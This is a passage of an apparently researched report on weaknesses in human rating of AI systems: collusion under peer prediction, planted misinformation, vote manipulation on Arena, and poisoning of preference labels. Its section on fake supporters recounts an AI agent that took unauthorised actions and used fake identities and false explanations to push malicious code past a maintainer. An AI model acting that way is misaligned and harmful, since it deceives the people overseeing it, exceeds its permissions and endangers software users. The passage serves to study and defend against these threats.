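| Always pick the longer answer | 100% | 50% | $0.50 |

Raters no longer profit from always clicking on the left, but they would earn as much if they all reversed every answer as if they all answered honestly. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) proves that this is unavoidable for a large class of payment rules if the designer doesn't know in advance how common each answer is. Raters have little reason to reverse their answers, so this may not matter much in practice.

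Always picking the longer answer is a bigger problem. It pays nearly three times as much as honesty in this example, and two raters could both start doing it without talking to each other, since length is easy to see. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) acknowledges that raters may earn more by coordinating on an unintended signal than by telling the truth. The payment could then strengthen many raters' existing bias towards long answers.

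The original peer prediction method has a related weakness. It rewards a person's report for predicting what another person will report, so if everyone else gives the same fixed answer, the best response is to give it too. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016) explain in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* that honesty usually isn't the behavior that earns a group the highest reward under this method. They show that, for questions with two possible answers, a small change to the method can generally make honesty the most rewarding.

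Even with such changes, the fixed answer can be self-sustaining. In the scheme analysed in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023), participants gain nothing by being informative if they expect everyone after them to make the same uninformative report. But everyone except the first participant then earns nothing, so a group has good reason to prefer honesty. It is uncertain how often people would coordinate this way. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* mentions an earlier study in which such coordination did not appear to be a problem.

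### Answers that are more common than people expect

Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum in 2004. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. An answer then earns

$$\log \frac{\text{actual share}}{\text{predicted share}}$$

where the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. A separate payment rewards accurate predictions. The idea is that people tend to think their own opinion is more common than others think it is. Honest respondents can therefore expect their answers to turn out more popular than the group predicted.

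Suppose 40 out of 100 raters know that a fair coin is never due to land tails, and 60 believe that it can be. The 40 are familiar with the mistake and predict that only 30% of raters will answer correctly. The 60 see no reason for doubt and predict that only 10% will disagree with them. The geometric mean of all 100 predictions for the correct answer is 15.5%, so that answer scores $\log(0.40/0.155)$, or 0.95. The wrong answer is less common than predicted and scores −0.30. The minority scores higher, although nobody has told the developer which answer is right.

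*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* reports tests in which participants said which brand names and scientific terms they recognised from a list where a third of the items did not exist. The scoring heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise the invented items, and paying participants by their scores made them more honest.

The same idea works for choosing an answer as well as for paying people. Prelec, Seung and John McCoy published a paper on this in 2017, which MIT's *bayesian truth serum* page lists along with projects on medical diagnosis, chess and political forecasting. Overcoming Bias' *Surprising Popularity* explains that, under this method, an answer is more likely to be true if it is more popular than people predicted. In the coin example, people predicted on average that 18% would give the correct answer, and 40% did, so the method picks it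 over the majority's answer.

This method only partly solves the problem of shared errors, because it needs some raters who know the right answer and also know that others get it wrong. Suppose only 15 raters know about the coin, and they optimistically expect half of all raters to agree with them. The average predicted share for the right answer is then 16%, slightly above the actual 15%, so the method picks the wrong answer. If nobody knows the right answer, the method can't help. The predictions are also uninformative if raters agree to give the same answer and to predict that everyone will give it.

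### When the best rater looks like the worst

Apart from the prediction methods, all these techniques measure how much a rater's labels differ from something the developer already has, such as known answers, an expert's labels, the rater's own earlier labels or other raters' choices. They are good at finding people who click at random but much less useful for catching a mistake that most raters make. They can even penalise a rater who avoids that mistake.

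A shared misconception can make this method rank raters in the wrong order. Suppose Ana is right 90% of the time and Ben and Cara 70%, as before, but Ben and Cara now share a misconception that raises their agreement with each other from 58% to 82%. Each still agrees with Ana 66% of the time. The earlier calculation would then put Ana's accuracy at 70% and Ben's and Cara's at 90%, reversing the true figures, and collecting more labels would only make the developer more confident in the wrong ranking.

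Raters with a legitimate minority preference can suffer in the same way. If most raters like detailed answers and a few prefer brief ones, Dawid and Skene's method treats the majority's preference as correct and the other raters as inaccurate. Someone who disagrees with the inferred answers more than half the time gets a negative weight, so their vote for a brief answer would count as evidence for the detailed one. Huang and colleagues say that their inferred preference is a statistical summary rather than an objectively correct answer, but their model still learns little from raters who disagree with that preference. Gold questions carry a similar risk if the answer key only records the developers' preferences. Filtering by consistency can also remove good raters, as it may have done in PluriHarms.

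A developer can have a specialist check some of the disputed labels before discounting a rater who often disagrees with the others. If the rater had clicked at random, most of their disputed labels would be wrong. In this example, Ana disagrees with both Ben and Cara on a quarter of all pairs, and a specialist who checked 20 of those pairs would find her right on about 15.

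## Coordinated false content and coordinated raters

Raters can share a mistake by accident, such as the belief that a coin is due to land tails. Someone can also cause a shared mistake on purpose, either by planting a false claim where honest raters will look for information, or by recruiting or inventing raters who all vote the same way. These two threats need different defences. Checking identities doesn't help against a planted claim, because the raters who believe it are real people doing their best. If raters decided how to vote before they saw the question, giving them a list of reliable sources won't change their votes.

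### How repetition raises belief

People are more likely to believe a statement they have seen before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino demonstrated it in 1977 by having students rate plausible statements on three occasions, two weeks apart. Some statements appeared every time and the rest were new. Students found the repeated statements more believable as the sessions went on, whether they were true or false.

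The usual explanation is that a familiar statement is easier to process, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth. Knowledge offers only partial protection. Fazio and colleagues found in *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth* (2015) that repeating false statements, such as that a sari is the pleated skirt worn by Scots, made them seem truer even to people who knew the right answer.

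These experiments used short statements with no arguments attached, and the participants weren't rating AI systems, so the effect on raters is an inference. Raters would probably find an AI system's false claim more plausible if they had already seen it on several websites. A debater might also gain a little by repeating a claim in every round, although an opponent could repeat the denial just as often.

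### What happens when people look a claim up

A rater who doubts a claim can search for it online. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, tested whether such searches help in five experiments with members of the American public. They chose popular news articles from mainstream and low-quality outlets and, in most experiments, sent them to participants within two or three days of publication. They treated the most common verdict among professional fact-checkers as the correct answer for each article.

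In two experiments, the researchers compared people who were told to search with people who were not. In the other three, each person judged an article before and after searching. The table gives the percentage-point change in the share of articles that people rated as true.

| Experiment | Comparison | False articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Different people | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2 | Same people, before and after | +7.1 | +2.1 |
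| 3 | As in 2, but 3 to 6 months after publication | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4 | As in 2, only articles about COVID-19 | +6.7 | +3.0 |
| 5 | Different people, with software recording their searches | +10.7 | +15.0 |

Belief in false articles rose every time, and each rise was statistically significant. In the first experiment, the rise was 5.7 points, so people who were told to search were 19% more likely to accept a false article than people who were not. In the second, 17.6% of those who had correctly called an article false changed their verdict to true after searching, while 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true changed to false.

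Searching usually raised belief in true articles as well, though the increases in experiments 2 and 4 could be due to chance. The gap between belief in true and false articles widened a little in experiments 1 and 5 and narrowed in the other three. Searching therefore seems to have made people more willing to believe what they had read, but not much better at telling true articles from false ones.

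This may be because, in the recorded searches, Google returned at least one unreliable news site to 38% of people who searched for a false article, compared with 15% for a true one. Aslett and colleagues attribute this to "data voids", topics that only unreliable sites write about. One false article claimed that COVID-19 rules were leading to an "engineered famine". Of the searches that included the word "engineered", 63% returned an unreliable site. None of the searches that included "famine" but not "engineered" did, presumably because reliable outlets don't use the phrase. Of the searches that copied a false article's headline or web address, 77% returned an unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches.

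People who saw only very reliable sites were no more likely to believe a false article than people who hadn't searched. This doesn't prove that better results would have protected the others, because the results depended on what each person typed. People with weaker digital skills were more likely to paste in the headline, and they may also have been easier to convince.

*COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* found the opposite effect in a smaller study. After 104 people watched misleading videos and then searched online, their average rating of the content's credibility fell from 2.2 to 1.9. They had found the videos fairly unconvincing to begin with. Searching may also work better once reliable sites have had time to respond to a claim, but Aslett and colleagues' third experiment is evidence against relying on that.

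None of these participants were rating AI systems. The closest evidence comes from Recchia and colleagues' freelancers, whose online research made them more confident in GPT-4's answers even when the answers were wrong, though nobody had planted false content for them to find. Raters who check answers on obscure subjects, where a few pages can fill the search results, are probably more exposed to planted content than those who check well-known facts.

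### Sites that repeat each other

Planted claims are persuasive partly because several sites seem to confirm them. Suppose a rater thinks a claim is 50% likely to be true, and a careful news site is twice as likely to report it if it is true as if it is false. If three such sites each checked the claim independently, their reports would justify raising that to 89%. If two of them copied the third, the rater has only one piece of evidence and should raise it only to 67%. Low-quality outlets often reuse each other's stories, and the copying is hard to see from a page of search results.

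Pravda, one large network of this kind, consists of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their 450 replies. Some prompts were neutral questions, while others assumed the claim was true or asked for an article promoting it.

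*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov et al., 2025) found a much smaller problem. Only 5% of the chatbot replies collected repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites, usually with a warning. Most of these references appeared in replies to questions that reliable outlets had hardly covered, so Alyukov and colleagues blame gaps in information more than deliberate manipulation of chatbots. The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference between the two studies, and neither rate applies to chatbot replies in general.

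Both studies tested AI systems, so they provide no direct evidence about how people judge. They still matter for human oversight because a rater may ask a chatbot to check a claim, and the chatbot may draw on the same planted pages as the answer under review. Their agreement would then be poor evidence that the claim is true. An AI judge that searches the web could also be misled by planted pages, though neither study tested one.

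### Fake supporters for a piece of code

In July 2026, an AI agent created false agreement while a person was checking its work. AISI was testing how well AI agents could complete a cybersecurity exercise, and had given them internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters (*Incident Report*, 2026). In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

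In the most serious case, the agent proposed a change that would have inserted malicious code into a public software project. It had researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, and it used fake identities to press one of them to approve the change. The maintainer refused.

According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), which relays reporting by Reuters, a student named Sinan Can Demir had warned the maintainer. The agent then altered the code and claimed that the malicious part was left over from private testing. Using a second account it had also created, it posed as a user who had reviewed the change and wanted it. Demir did not know he was arguing with an AI system, and he began to doubt his conclusion. He then ran the code in an isolated environment and examined it with help from Claude, which confirmed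 that it was malicious.

The second account gave Demir no new evidence because both accounts belonged to the same agent. He got useful evidence from a test whose result didn't depend on anyone's opinion. Paid raters often have no such test, and with a few minutes per answer, they have little time to use one.

This was a real person checking an AI system's work under pressure, but it is one case and not an experiment, so it can't show how often such pressure succeeds. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. It says its own set-up partly enabled the behaviour. In some runs, for instance, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe the exercise had no solution within the rules. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. It also says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several of the cases, because it depended on people being alert.

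### What a few coordinated votes do to a panel

Raters who coordinate on a false answer do far more damage than the same number who click at random. If seven raters are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 87% of the time. If two of them click at random, this falls to 79%. If those two always vote for the false answer, it falls to 53%, because at least four of the five honest raters have to be right. With three such raters, all four honest ones have to be right, which happens 24% of the time.

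A larger panel doesn't help if the proportion stays the same. When honest raters are right with probability $p$, a very large panel still reaches the right answer only if the share of raters who always vote for the false one is below

$$1 - \frac{1}{2p}$$

For $p = 0.7$ the limit is two in seven, or about 29%. It rises to 44% if honest raters are right 90% of the time and falls to 9% if they are right 55% of the time. Coordinated voting is therefore most effective on hard questions, where a developer also most needs several opinions.

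### Votes on public leaderboards

Researchers have studied vote manipulation most closely on Arena, the website where visitors compare two anonymous models. The site uses the Bradley-Terry formula to turn their votes into a ranking. Anyone can vote, and companies have a commercial interest in the result.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) simulated manipulation on a copy of about 1.7 million past votes. The researchers worked with the site's developers and did not alter the live ranking. They found that the models' anonymity offered little protection, because simple software could recognise a chosen model's answers more than 95% of the time.

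Moving a model in the top five by one place took between 163 and 3,125 votes in the simulation. Two of the eight moves in the paper's table took more than 1,000 votes, although its text says that all took fewer. The false votes equalled between 0.7% and 6.4% of the votes each model already had. Lower-ranked models had fewer votes and were easier to move. But the site shows each visitor two models at random, so a manipulator would seldom see the target model. Raising the second-placed model to first took 696 votes but about 45,000 conversations.

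Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, compared careless and malicious voting on a smaller set of 55,000 Arena votes. When they replaced 10% of the votes with random ones to simulate careless voting, rankings shifted unpredictably, with one of the three models they followed rising five places and another falling five. When 10% of votes deliberately favoured a model, all three rose as intended, by 4 to 11 places.

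These were middle-ranked models with few votes in the data, so a few places may represent a small difference in quality. The order at the top can be just as fragile. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that removing the most influential 0.003% of votes changed which model came first. That is one or two votes in a set of 50,000. This can happen without any cheating, because the two leading models were nearly tied. A ranking based on expert raters and carefully written questions was noticeably more stable.

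All these studies used real votes from people comparing AI systems, but researchers simulated the bad votes. Arena's developers told the 2025 researchers that they knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking. If someone did succeed, the error could spread, because developers of several automatic benchmarks cite agreement with Arena as evidence of quality, as Zhao and colleagues point out.

### Poisoned labels and feedback

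Malicious preference labels can affect a model itself as well as its rank. Shen and colleagues found that a reward model can tolerate a large share of randomly swapped labels, but an attacker would choose which labels to corrupt. Suppose 100 of 10,000 labels are about one medicine, and 90 of those favour the right answer. Adding 81 labels for the wrong answer would put it ahead by 91 to 90. The added labels would make up less than 1% of the total, so a developer who checks only the overall error rate would see almost no change.

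The share of bad labels an attacker needs depends on the attacker's aim. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a proof by Nika and colleagues that an attacker who can only add labels must add a number proportional to the size of the original data set, so a large data set offers some protection. Other work finds that corrupting a small, well-chosen part of the existing labels can be enough. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes an experiment in which flipped labels made a model's answers noticeably longer without much effect on its behaviour elsewhere.

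The same paper reports that in PoisonBench, a set of tests for this problem, the effect grew log-linearly with the share of poisoned data. It infers that a small increase in the share can have a disproportionately large effect, which is true only when the share is small. Each doubling of the share adds about the same amount of harm, so an increase from 1% to 2% adds about as much as one from 5% to 10%. A developer who removes half of the bad labels would remove much less than half of the harm.

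User feedback is more exposed to manipulation than paid labelling, because anyone with an account can give it. Hilel and colleagues reported in *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) that a single user's votes on replies could change what a model told other users, if the developer trained on those votes. OpenAI's account of the April 2025 GPT-4o update, which involved no attack, suggests that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can shift a deployed model's behaviour within one release.

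Some training methods tolerate bad labels, but many of them deal with random mistakes or changes in the kind of data rather than deliberate attacks. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), which proposes its own defence, describes this limitation in the earlier methods it lists for training on labels collected in advance.

### Raters who paste in an AI's answer

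Raters can also act alike without coordinating if they ask the same chatbot. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid crowdworkers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts. They estimated from keystrokes and a classifier for AI-written text that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. The estimate is old and comes from a small writing task. Choosing between two answers takes less effort than summarising, so raters may be less tempted to use a chatbot for it, though many rating jobs also require written reasons.

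When several raters copy the same source, each of them can become more accurate while the panel's majority vote becomes less accurate. Suppose seven raters are each right 70% of the time, with independent errors, so the majority is right 87% of the time. If three of them start copying a chatbot that is right 80% of the time, the majority's accuracy falls to 84%, because the other four must all be right to outvote the copiers when the chatbot is wrong. With a fourth copier, the majority would always match the chatbot and be right 80% of the time. If the three raters instead each reached 80% accuracy with independent errors, the majority would be right 92% of the time.

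The developer would see more agreement and could mistake it for an improvement. Methods that estimate accuracy from agreement, such as Dawid and Skene's, would tend to give the copiers extra weight. If the chatbot also resembles the model under evaluation, the copiers may miss the errors that the developer hired people to find.

In a follow-up study, Veselovsky and colleagues tried asking workers not to use AI and making it harder to copy and paste. Together, these measures cut estimated AI use by about half, from around 30%. Summaries from workers who were asked not to use AI contained less of the essential information, so a developer who wants independent human judgement may have to accept work that looks worse.

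### Checks on identity, speed and similarity

Identity and rate checks work by making manipulation expensive. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* writes the cost as

$$\left\lceil \frac{N}{m} \right\rceil c_{\text{account}} + N\,c_{\text{action}} + c_{\text{detector}}$$

where $N$ is the number of actions needed, $m$ is the number allowed per account, and the three costs are those of an account, an action and the software that recognises the target model. Without any defences, one account is enough and the total is about \$440, nearly all of it for the software. If each account may hold only 50 conversations, the 45,000 conversations in the earlier example require 900 accounts. Requiring a verified phone number raises the price of each account, and a puzzle that is hard for automated programs raises the price of each action.

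Arena already had bot detection and limits on use, and was adding a login when the researchers published. Such checks also affect honest users, who may ask different questions once they are no longer anonymous. In October 2024, Zhao and colleagues submitted 100 automated conversations to Arena and voted in them without being stopped. They voted for ties to avoid distorting the ranking. A wealthy manipulator could also pay real people to vote, which the 2025 researchers consider almost impossible to stop.

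To detect unusual voting patterns, the researchers also propose calculating how probable a user's votes would be if they came from an ordinary user, and flagging those in the least probable 1%. By design, this also flags about 1% of honest users. It catches someone who votes for one model and picks at random otherwise, but not someone whose other votes follow the published ranking. To detect people who copy the ranking, the researchers suggest publishing a slightly altered version. Larger alterations make copying easier to detect but make the ranking less useful to everyone else.

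The corresponding test for a panel of paid raters is whether any pair agrees too often. Two independent raters who are each right 70% of the time should agree on about 58 of 100 two-choice questions, give or take 10. If they agree on 90, something probably links them. But the link may be innocent, as with Wen and colleagues' students, who made the same mistakes because they tested programs in the same way. A panel of 400 raters also has 79,800 pairs to compare, so a test with a 1% false alarm rate would flag about 800 pairs even if every rater were honest and independent.

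The test is weakest when raters coordinate on only a few questions. Two people who act together on 10 questions out of 100 and judge the rest separately would agree on about 62 questions, well within the normal range. Disagreement with other raters isn't a reliable warning sign either. Zhao and colleagues had four motivated students compare AI answers to open-ended questions, with clear criteria and no time limit, and kappa never exceeded 0.27. They suggest comparing each person's overall ranking of the models with other people's, because these rankings tend to agree more than individual choices do.

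None of these checks would stop an honest rater from believing a planted page. A developer can instead restrict raters to vetted sources, which fits the finding that people who saw only very reliable sites were not misled. However, vetted sources may not cover a recent or obscure claim, and a rater could take the lack of coverage as evidence against something true. Verifying quotations in a debate doesn't solve the problem of planted pages, because an accurate quotation from a planted page can still contain a false claim.

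### Ratings that need agreement across a divide

Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, takes a different approach to raters who vote as a bloc. Volunteers write short corrections to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate whether each note is helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Wojcik and colleagues (2022) describe the method in *Birdwatch*, named after an early version of the feature. It predicts the rating that user $u$ gives note $n$ as

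$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

A rating of "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0. Here $\mu$ is a general baseline, $i_u$ is how generous the user is, and $f_u$ and $f_n$ are the positions of the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints. The product $f_u f_n$ is positive when the two are on the same side. The remaining term, $i_n$, is the note's helpfulness after allowing for viewpoint, and X normally displays a note when $i_n$ reaches about 0.40. The algorithm has no separate data on anyone's politics and fits all these numbers to the ratings. The fitting penalizes large values, more strictly for $i_n$ than for the viewpoint terms, so the model attributes ratings to viewpoint where possible.

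Suppose 80 raters have a viewpoint of +1, 20 have a viewpoint of −1, and $\mu + i_u$ is 0.2 for everyone. All 80 raters in the first group find a note helpful, and none of the 20 in the second group do. If we ignore the penalty, the formula fits these ratings with $f_n = 0.5$ and $i_n = 0.3$, so X doesn't display the note even though 80% of raters found it helpful. If 70% of each group find another note helpful, its $f_n$ is 0 and its $i_n$ is 0.5, so X displays it. A bloc therefore gains little by voting for its own side's notes, however large it is.

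The method is more vulnerable to people inside the smaller group. If 10 of its 20 members reject the second note regardless of its merits, support in their group falls to 35% and $i_n$ to about 0.33, so the note disappears. It would still have 63% support in a simple vote. If ten people in the larger group did the same, $i_n$ would fall only to about 0.46.

*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong et al., 2025) reports a similar weakness in simulations. Between 5% and 20% of raters, acting together, could suppress helpful notes of their choice. Even without manipulation, the algorithm withheld many helpful notes because it was sensitive to ordinary polarisation. Because the raters were simulated, the share needed on the real platform could be different.

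The method would be hard to apply to preference labels because it needs many ratings per item and a long record for each rater. MultiPref had only four raters per pair, and many data sets have one. The method would also reject good answers that people legitimately disagree about, such as a brief reply that only some like. Agreement between opposing groups also doesn't prove that a note is accurate, because a note that repeats a popular misconception could score well with people of every political view.
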